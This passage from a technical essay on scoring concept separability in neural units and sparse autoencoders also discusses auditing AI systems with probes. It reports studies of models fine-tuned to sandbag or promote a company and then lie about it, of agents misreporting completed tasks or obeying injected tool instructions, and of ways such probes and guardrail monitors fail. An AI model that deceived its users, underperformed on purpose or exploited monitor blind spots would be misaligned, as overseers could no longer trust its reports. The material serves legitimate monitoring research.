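UniBound suits independent factors better than topic labels. Suppose each text has one of 14 topics and a layer has one perfect detector per topic. If 13 detectors are inactive, the text must belong to the 14th topic, so those 13 units contain all the information about that topic. UniBound is 0 for this ideal layer, while the MIG is 0.98. UniBound is also hard to estimate for large layers. A probe gives only a lower limit on the information in the other units, and subtracting too little makes the score too high.

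### Where the scores disagree

Different scores can lead researchers to choose different models. Carbonneau and colleagues trained an image model with 36 combinations of settings on each of two datasets and ranked the resulting models by each score. Many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and some were reversed, even among scores meant to measure the same property.

Locatello and colleagues describe two models that look about equally disentangled when one unit at a time is varied and the image redrawn. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94). To find the source of such conflicts, the team applied several rules to the same table. The rules behind MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely, as expected, because all three measure compactness, while DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. Changing the table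 while keeping the rule also changed the rankings, so both the table and the rule contribute to the disagreement.

Hsu and colleagues found a conflict within compactness itself. They compared their own method, which limits each unit to ten values, with β-TCVAE on four image datasets:

| Score | Property | Hsu and colleagues' method | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoM | modularity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
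| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| InfoC | compactness | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DCI completeness | compactness | 0.47 | 0.27 |

InfoMEC and DCI have the same top scorer for modularity but not for compactness. Across all the models in the study, the rank correlation between the two metrics was 0.80 for modularity and 0.59 for compactness. Some loss of compactness was unavoidable, because a single unit with ten values can't fully encode a factor with as many as 40.

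A layer with more active units than concepts can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, as Hsu and colleagues point out. An SAE tested on a handful of topics is always in this position, so we should expect a low compactness score. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the properties separately, and the concepts too. An average of 0.5 across concepts could mean that every concept is half separated, or that half of them are separated perfectly and the rest not at all.

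### Split and absorbed concepts

A wide SAE may divide a concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Instead of one latent for sports, it might have latents for football, tennis and so on. Suppose the latents divide the sports stories equally and never fire on anything else, with half of all stories about sports:

| Latents sharing the concept | Information in the best latent (bits) | Its balanced accuracy | Gap | Information in all of them (bits) |
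|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

Each latent here may represent a single, narrower concept. It scores badly only because the label is broader than what it detects, so a test with a fixed list of broad labels puts wide SAEs at a disadvantage. A sparse probe can measure how the concept is split across latents. With four latents, the probe's balanced accuracy is 0.63 when it reads one, 0.75 when it reads two, 0.88 when it reads three and 1 when it reads all four.

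In feature absorption, a general latent develops systematic exceptions. For example, a sports latent might fire on every sports story except those about football, where only a football latent fires. Because every football story is also a sports story, the football latent can supply the sports part of the signal too, which makes the sports latent unnecessary on those stories. SAE training can encourage this because it penalises total activity, and using both latents adds to that total. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied may be a case of this, since it is silent on the Arabic prefix for "the" while another latent fires.

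Absorption barely changes most scores. If football makes up a tenth of sports stories, the general latent still has 0.76 bits of information, a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and a gap of 0.71. You can't tell from these numbers that the stories it misses are all about football, and switching the latent off to remove sports would leave football untouched.

We can detect absorption by collecting the concept inputs on which the main latent is inactive and checking whether one other latent is active on most of them. That latent should also add the general concept's direction to the rebuilt activations. Otherwise, it may represent only football, while the sports latent fails for another reason. *SAEBench* includes a test for absorption.

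### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Two papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference proposed scores for how far an SAE's latents represent single concepts. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled concepts for its Feature Monosemanticity Score. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026), this score is based on how a classifier's performance on a concept changes when latents are removed or added.

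Both changes are informative, as the examples in this section show. The table gives the best balanced accuracy from the concept's most informative latent alone, from the remaining latents, and from the most informative latent plus one other.

| Layer | Best latent | Without it | With one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect latent | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two identical latents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept split between two latents | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
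| A tenth of the concept absorbed | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Exclusive or | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Only the perfect latent has high accuracy, a large loss after removal, and no gain from an addition. The classifier must be nonlinear to reach 1 in the last row.

Härle and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs do not fully isolate concepts. Their Guided SAE uses concept labels during training to tie chosen latents to chosen concepts. In tests on toxicity, writing style and private attributes, it improved monosemanticity and allowed finer control of a model's output with less loss of quality. A method trained on labels should do well on a score that uses labels, so the finer control is stronger evidence for the method than the improved monosemanticity.

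### Similarity among the inputs that activate a unit

The MonoSemanticity score (MS), from Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, needs no labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other:

1. Run a large set of images through a separate image model, the encoder, and compute the cosine similarity *s_nm* of every pair of images.
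2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result *a_n* for image *n*.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations:

MS = Σ_(n<m) *a_n a_m s_nm* / Σ_(n<m) *a_n a_m*

Suppose a unit's rescaled activation is 1 on two photos of parrots and 0.5 on a photo of a ruler. If the parrot photos have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photo, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5. If the activation on the ruler photo fell to 0.1, the score would rise to 0.77.

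Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgment with 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept, the majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

In CLIP, a model that links images and text, no original neuron scored above 0.01 in any of the five layers tested. The best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1. Even in an SAE with as many latents as the layer had neurons, about 90% of latents scored higher than the original neurons.

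Part of this contrast comes from the formula. Suppose a dense neuron reaches its maximum on every parrot photo and nowhere else, parrots make up one image in a thousand, and the neuron's rescaled activation averages 0.5 on all other images. Pairs of parrots then receive about four millionths of the total weight, so the score is essentially the average similarity of unrelated images. The neuron would score as badly as one that responds to nothing in particular, even though its strongest activations are all on parrots. Sparse latents avoid this problem because their activation is zero on most images.

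For the same reason, the score depends on the base rate. If every pair of sports inputs has a similarity of 0.5 and every other pair has a similarity of 0, the example unit scores 0.44 when half the inputs are about sports and 0.01 when 1% are, but its ROC area is the same in both cases.

Similarity and separation scores also penalize different things. A latent that fires on one parrot photo in twenty and on nothing else can have a very high MS, because the score doesn't count the parrots it misses. A perfect detector of a varied concept, such as "things that burn", could have a low MS because the images look unalike. A high MS can be evidence that a unit's inputs belong together, but it can't establish which concept they share or how much of it the unit covers. Pach and colleagues also found that high-scoring latents don't always have precise effects. For example, activating a "golden retriever"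 latent could make a model write about any dog.

The MS also depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images at 0.07 in one encoder, 0.33 in another and 0.52 in CLIP, and the MS rose in the same order. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one encoder and no better than chance with another.

Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, does not use an encoder. For each pair of images that activate a given latent, it divides the number of SAE latents active on both images by the number active on either, then averages these ratios to score the latent. Its correlation with the MS exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs when the MS used the encoder with the lowest average similarity.

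This score has its own bias, because it measures similarity using the latents of the SAE being tested. Suppose two parrot photos share one parrot latent and each activates nine others that the other photo doesn't. Their overlap is 1/19, or 0.05. If the SAE had ten identical parrot latents instead of one, the overlap would be 10/28, or 0.36. So duplicates that reduce the MIG to zero would raise this score.

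### Averaging over thousands of latents

The final choice is which latents to include. Three invented SAEs illustrate this choice, each with 1,000 latents that are scored from 0 to 1. In SAE A, every latent scores 0.20. In SAE B, half the latents never fire and score 0, while the rest score 0.30. In SAE C, ten latents score 0.90 and the others score 0.05.

| | SAE A | SAE B | SAE C |
|---|---|---|---|
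| Average over all latents | **0.20** | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Average over active latents | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.06 |
| Best latent | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.90** |

Each SAE scores best under one rule. Researchers use all of these rules. Fereidouni and colleagues average over a layer's units, Filus and Pokuciński average over latents with non-zero scores, and Pach and colleagues report both the best latent and the full range.

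Pach and colleagues' results confirm that the choice between scoring the best latent and scoring all latents matters in practice. The best latent's MS reached 1 in every CLIP layer when the SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. But scores across all latents rose only up to a fourfold expansion and then declined, and the widest SAE scored lower than the one with no expansion.

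The best-latent rule favours wide SAEs partly because they offer more chances for a high score. A latent that fires on just two nearly identical photos has an MS close to 1, and a wide SAE probably has more latents that fire so rarely. Scoring the chosen latent on new images would reduce this advantage.

Averaging a label-based score over all latents causes a different problem. With 14 topics and 16,000 latents, most latents will represent something that has no label. Carbonneau and colleagues simulated a perfect representation of eight factors and measured only some of the factors. The MIG and DCI scores held up, but two modularity scores that treat all units alike fell. InfoM also gives equal weight to every active unit, so in an SAE its value would depend mostly on latents unrelated to any topic, whose scores are largely estimation error. Weighting latents by their total information, much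 as DCI weights units by importance, reduces this problem.

Pach and colleagues plot the scores of all latents in descending order, which avoids having to choose a single average and shows the share of good latents separately from their number. The widest SAEs had a smaller share of latents with a high MS than narrower ones, but a larger number of them. A wide SAE would therefore be better for finding one clean latent for a particular concept, and a narrower one for interpreting latents picked at random.

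## Matching the score to the question of an audit

After scoring a model's units, an auditor may want to claim that a unit flags a dangerous behavior while the model is in use, that changing the unit would change the behavior, or that the model doesn't represent some concept at all. A separability score can make these claims more or less plausible, but it doesn't establish any of them. Each claim needs its own measurement, and a second one to check whether the first is misleading.

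### A unit that flags the behavior in use

Suppose a unit detects a behavior with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the behavior occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 show the behavior and the unit flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94%, although the unit's balanced accuracy is 0.97. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

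The score that supports this claim is therefore precision at the base rate expected in use, calculated from recall and the false-alarm rate at a fixed cutoff. The ROC area can't replace it, because it averages over all cutoffs, including those with far too many false alarms. Three studies from October 2026 report both kinds of number for probes on language models:

- Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes can recognise high-stakes requests and predict that a model is about to refuse.
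- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, looked for false claims in what AI agents tell their users about completed tasks.
- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, looked for false denials by a model that they had trained to promote a fictional company and to deny doing so. The model does this only if its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer.

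The last column gives the recall that the ROC area would imply if the probe's scores were Gaussian with equal variances.

| What the probe detects | ROC area | False-alarm rate | Recall | Recall if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 47% |
| Coming refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 52% |
| False claims by agents | 0.979 | 1% | 19% | 71% |
| False denials, enterprise customers | 0.997 | 2% | 94% | 97% |
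| Denials, free users | 0.75 | 2% | 2% | 14% |

Among the first three probes, the one with the highest area has by far the lowest recall. It found 7 of 37 runs with false claims at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%, so a small change in the cutoff greatly changes its recall. The sample is small, and the false-alarm rate counts single turns of a conversation while recall counts whole runs. The probe also read the activations of a second model that processed the agents' transcripts, so it did not measure the internal state of the agents that made the false claims.

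### Choosing the cutoff

False alarms add up if a task gives the monitor several chances to raise one. With ten independent chances at 5% each, about 40% of harmless tasks trigger an alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Gao tested this with agents that had read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor ranked single attempts well, with a ROC area of 0.92. But at a cutoff meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

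A strict cutoff also takes a lot of data to set. If an auditor sets it at the highest score among *m* independent contrast inputs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^*m*. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the auditor needs

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

The required number of inputs is 59 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 32,000 for the one in 10,500 from the example. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent contrast cases, which is too few even for a rate of 10%. The procedure therefore set no cutoff, which is better than reporting zero false alarms from a monitor that never fires.

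Some of the low recall in the table comes from cautious cutoffs. Gao set the cutoffs for the first two probes to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and the rates on the test data were only 1.0% and 1.8%. Looser cutoffs would have raised recall, but with a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

### When the inputs or the model change

The guaranteed limit on false alarms holds only if the inputs in use resemble those used to set the cutoff. In Gao's tests on agents, cutoffs meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases.

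*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports much larger changes. The team trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which ordinary code surrounded a request.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
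|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging dilutes the attack's signal until the probe misses it. Taking the highest scores causes false alarms, because every additional token is another chance to exceed the cutoff. The third probe mostly avoids both problems, although its training data contained no long inputs either. A test on short prompts alone would have shown little difference in false alarms between the three.

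The same inputs can produce different scores after a model update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set cutoffs for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a newer public version while keeping the probe and cutoff unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ROC area changed by at most 0.0058, because it stays the same if all scores move together. If the scores of harmless prompts are Gaussian, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to explain the largest rise. In the first half of the comparisons, Shire and Kim restored the intended rate by resetting the cutoff on stored harmless prompts, without new labels.

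A useful second score for this claim is the share of unlabelled traffic that raises an alarm. If the behavior is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so this share is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. In the example with one case in 10,000, it is 1.009% against a true rate of 1%. But the share can't be used to detect missed cases, because it would fall only to 1.000% if the unit's recall dropped from 95% to zero. The averaging probe in the table would pass this check on long inputs, where it raised few alarms but missed nearly every attack. To monitor recall, the auditor has to insert known cases into realistic inputs, as Kramár and colleagues did.

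A second detector can make low precision tolerable. Suppose a language model reviews every flagged input in the example and confirms 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the unit's, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 0.94% to 47%. In a related design, Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of inputs to the language model gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. In practice the two detectors will probably share some mistakes, since the same harmless security questions can cause false alarms in both.

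### A unit that changes the behavior

A unit can separate a concept perfectly and still have no influence, for instance if every later layer gives it a weight of zero. A unit with influence may affect only some of the inputs that contain the concept, and many that don't. Setting the example unit to zero changes nothing on the half of sports stories where it is already zero. In a collection with 1% sports stories, 95% of the stories it does change are about something else.

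Only an intervention can support this claim. The number to report is the selective effect, which is the change on concept inputs minus the change on other inputs. Fereidouni and colleagues measured this effect when they tested whether more separable layers allow cleaner removal of a concept. Two language models labelled texts from the five datasets used to compute the separability scores. The researchers edited units in the last layer, at the token where the model gives its label, and measured how much accuracy fell for the target concept and for the others. They silenced the chosen units completely or suppressed them partially, using four methods, most of which depended on how typical the activation was of the concept.

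Silencing units was often indiscriminate. Using it to remove a part of speech from the smaller Gemma SAE lowered accuracy by 0.617 for both the target and the other parts of speech, so the selective effect was zero. The paper's own method, which suppresses units only partially, lowered accuracy by 0.519 for the target and 0.303 for the others. In the original model, silencing had a selective effect of 0.115, although that model had a lower separability score than the SAE. Silencing worked better in the SAE than in the original model in only 19 of 40 Gemma comparisons, while the paper's method worked better in the SAE in 38. For DeepSeek-R1, however, silencing worked better in the SAE in all ten comparisons.

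These differences contribute to the correlations between separability and selective effect, which were 0.77 for partial suppression and 0.66 for silencing. There are at most 35 layer averages, from two original models and five SAEs on the same five datasets. Because the SAEs had both higher separability scores and larger selective effects than the original models, pooling the two groups can produce a strong correlation even if separability predicts little within either group.

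The published figures for Gemma allow a partial check. For the original model and its two sparser SAEs, the correlation for partial suppression is 0.82 over all 15 points. It is weaker but still positive within each group, at 0.56 for the original model and 0.64 and 0.65 for the SAEs. However, each group has only five points, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and none of these three does.

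The selective effect also depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, because accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value. In the smaller SAE, all five methods lowered accuracy on the target by 0.33 to 0.34 on DBpedia and by about 0.62 on AG News, which was probably nearly all the accuracy the model had on each. The effect could therefore be larger on AG News regardless of how well the units separated the concepts.

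To use a unit's score to predict the effect of editing it, an auditor would first have to edit many units in a layer, one at a time, and correlate each unit's score with the selective effect of editing it. The units should have similar activity, because otherwise the correlation could just reflect that editing units that fire more often has a larger effect.

### Selective units that the network can spare

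Experiments that remove single units from image networks have given apparently conflicting results. According to Gale and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that units with high class-conditional mean selectivity were no more important to the network's performance than other units. Gale and colleagues also cite a 2018 ablation study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the class they were selective for more than recognition of other classes.

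Both results can be true. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that is essential to one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at overall performance would call that unit unimportant, but its effect on that class could be large. The first result may also reflect the weaknesses of that selectivity index more than the role of selective units.

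Even if removing a unit has no measurable effect, the network may still use it, because a duplicate unit may supply the same signal. An auditor should therefore remove groups of units with similar responses as well as single ones.

### Removing everything a probe can read

Amnesic probing extends this idea to a whole layer. It tests whether a model uses a concept by removing whatever a linear probe can read about it:

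1. Train a linear probe for the concept. Its weights form a vector *w*.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector *x* that lies along *w*, which gives *x* − (*w*·*x*/‖*w*‖²)*w*.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Let the model continue from the edited activations and measure how its output changes.
5. Remove the same number of random directions and measure the change again.

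If removing the concept's directions has no more effect than removing random ones, the model probably doesn't use the linear form of the concept at that layer for the task in question. It could still use a nonlinear form that survives the edit. A large effect is ambiguous too, because removing "sports" also removes whatever correlates with it in the data, such as story length. Balanced data or a second test that removes only the correlated property can reduce this problem.

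The reverse test is to add a direction to the activations, which researchers call steering. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found directions that detect when a language model is about to state something false, but steering along them corrected none of the false answers in any of the seven models tested. Such a direction is therefore a poor way to correct factual errors, even where it is a usable detector. But if a model hasn't learned the right answer, steering along one direction is unlikely to supply it, so this failure doesn't rule out that the direction affects the model's behavior in other ways.

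### Checking what an edit really changed

An edit can change a model's behavior for a different reason than the auditor assumes. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered a model that inspects photos of earthquake-damaged buildings. The unmodified model flagged only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings (27.0% recall) and gave no false alarms on 28 others. Zhou extracted a direction for fear from unrelated emotional photos and added it to the model's activations, which raised recall to 75.7%.

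Judged by recall alone, the edit made the model much better at recognising dangerous buildings. To check this, Zhou computed d′ from the model's decisions. If *H* is the recall, *F* the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

After steering, d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The reported values imply that the model now also gave a false alarm on 10 of the 28 other buildings. It was more likely to answer "unsafe" but no better at telling which buildings were unsafe. That may still be worthwhile, since missing an unsafe building can do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

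Zhou also added a random direction of the same size and a direction for happiness, and neither had a significant effect. Such controls are the main safeguard for a claim about changing behavior, because almost any large enough edit changes something. The test also has to use the behavior in question, because a few neurons in the study were necessary for recognising fear in the emotional photos but contributed nothing to the effect on buildings.

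### A concept the model doesn't seem to represent

The third claim is the hardest to support. Even if every unit in a layer has a low score for a concept, the concept may still be present. Two units may encode it only jointly, or the labels, the pooling rule or the choice of layer may have hidden it. It may also be spread across many units whose individual signals are too weak to show in the data. With 100 concept inputs and 100 contrast inputs, the 95% interval around an ROC area of 0.50 runs from about 0.42 to 0.58. The 400 weak units from the section on probes each have a true area of 0.56, so most would look uninformative in such a sample, although together they detect the concept almost perfectly.

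Training a probe on all units removes some of these explanations but not all. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) provides a test in which the right answer was known. It fine-tuned models to hide a behavior, such as doing badly on maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning openly mentioned the behavior, which is good evidence that they represented it. Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning, two of them probes, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models that were prompted to lie. On the fine-tuned models, these fell to between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.65.

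Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that "this model doesn't believe it has goal G".

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these fine-tuned models and one of their own. They trained probes on about 150,000 conversations containing true and false statements, and some probes took input from many layers and tokens at once. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and above 0.8 for two more. These probes could therefore clearly detect a concept that another set of probes could hardly detect.

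The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Balanced accuracy requires a cutoff that works on the new model, while the area under the ROC curve doesn't, so a shift in all scores would lower only balanced accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, which probably left the clearer cases.

The eighth model, the one that does badly on maths, had a ROC area of 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. An auditor who tested this model only without the example might have concluded that it didn't represent its own behavior. The score of the model that promotes a company also varied with context, with an area of 0.75 for free users and 0.997 for its other kind of user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when it speaks to a free user, the model in some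 sense doesn't believe it has the goal. The low score might be correct for that context but badly misleading about the model as a whole.

Writers can easily confuse the absence of a signal with a failure to find one. *Detection Without Correction* states that models with fewer than 400 million parameters contain no activation-level signal of a coming false answer at any position, but failed probes can show only that those probes, with that training data, didn't find one.

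### What a stronger negative result needs

The auditor first has to show that the method would have found the concept if it had been there. One way is to add a weak artificial signal to the activations, for example a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in 400 units, and check that the probe detects it. Another is to run the same procedure on a model known to represent the concept. For hidden goals, the auditor can use Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models. A method that fails on them should not be used to conclude that another model has no hidden goal.

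The search should then cover every layer, several token positions, and both linear and nonlinear probes. It should also include contexts that make the concept relevant, since an example in the conversation made such a difference to the maths model. The audit should report the upper end of the confidence interval, because "no significant difference" can mean that there were too few inputs.

A behavioral test is a good guard against mistaking low unit scores for the absence of a concept. An auditor can compare the model's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. If the outputs differ more than they do between harmless rewordings, the model must represent the difference somewhere, whatever the probes found. If even the full activation vectors differ no more than they do between rewordings, that is much better evidence of absence than any list of low unit scores.

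An audit that fails to find a concept should claim less than "the model doesn't represent this concept", because the first layer still contains the information for any concept that the input text determines. A defensible claim might be that no linear or small nonlinear probe, trained on 10,000 examples at any layer, had a ROC area above 0.55, and that the same procedure reliably found an artificial signal of a stated size. A better probe could still overturn this result, but the reader would know what the auditor tried.

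### What each measure can hide

The second score in each row takes little compute once the activations and labels are available, except in the last two rows, where it requires running the model again.

| Measure | What it assumes | What it can hide | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Contrast activations are well estimated, even in the tail | A few extreme activations supply nearly the whole score | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
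| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The weights of the concepts suit the claim | The size of the gap once the distributions stop overlapping | Wasserstein distance in standard deviations |
| Mutual information | The sample has the right base rate | A good unit for a rare concept scores low | ROC area |
| Wasserstein distance | The units share a scale | A large scale or a few outliers produce a high score | ROC area |
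| d′ | Both distributions are roughly Gaussian with equal variance | The concept changes the spread but not the mean | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| ROC area | Stronger activation means more evidence for the concept | Most alarms are false when the concept is rare | Precision at the base rate in use |
| Balanced accuracy | Both error rates matter equally | Rare activations that are almost certain evidence | Recall at a fixed precision |
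| Average precision | The test set has the base rate in use | A common concept gives every unit a high score | ROC area |
| Place-cell index | Activations are never negative, and zero means no response | One rare, strong activation dominates | Mutual information |
| Precision of the top activations | The strongest activations are typical | The unit misses most concept inputs | Recall |
| Mutual information gap | One unit per concept is ideal | Two perfect copies score zero | The best unit's own score |
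| Accuracy of a probe on a layer | The model uses what the probe can read | The model ignores the concept | Selective effect of removing it |
| Selective effect of an edit | The edit changes only the intended concept | Any edit of that size has the same effect | The same test with a random edit |

### What to state in a report

A reader can judge a separability score only if the report gives the choices behind it:

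- The labels: what counts as the concept, who or what assigned the labels, how often they are wrong, and whether they apply to tokens or passages. For passages, the pooling rule belongs here too.
- The contrast set, including any topics or kinds of input that it leaves out. If the auditor rewrote inputs to remove the concept, the report should say what else the rewriting changed.
- The base rate in the test data and the one expected in use. For a detector, add the cutoff, the data that set it, and whether a false alarm counts once per token, turn or task.
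- The weights of the concepts, and whether they are equal or follow natural frequency.
- The estimator: the formula with its logarithm base, the bins or probe, the treatment of zeros and outliers, any rule for rarely active units, and the number of inputs on which the unit was active.
- The score after shuffling the labels, computed with exactly the same steps.
- The number of units, layers, concepts and pooling rules in the search, and whether the final score comes from data that the search didn't use.
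- The raw distributions, as one histogram for the concept and one for the contrast set, with exact zeros in a separate bar and an axis that reaches the largest activation. For the example unit, this is the table of six probabilities at the start, from which a reader can recompute every score for a single unit under any base rate.
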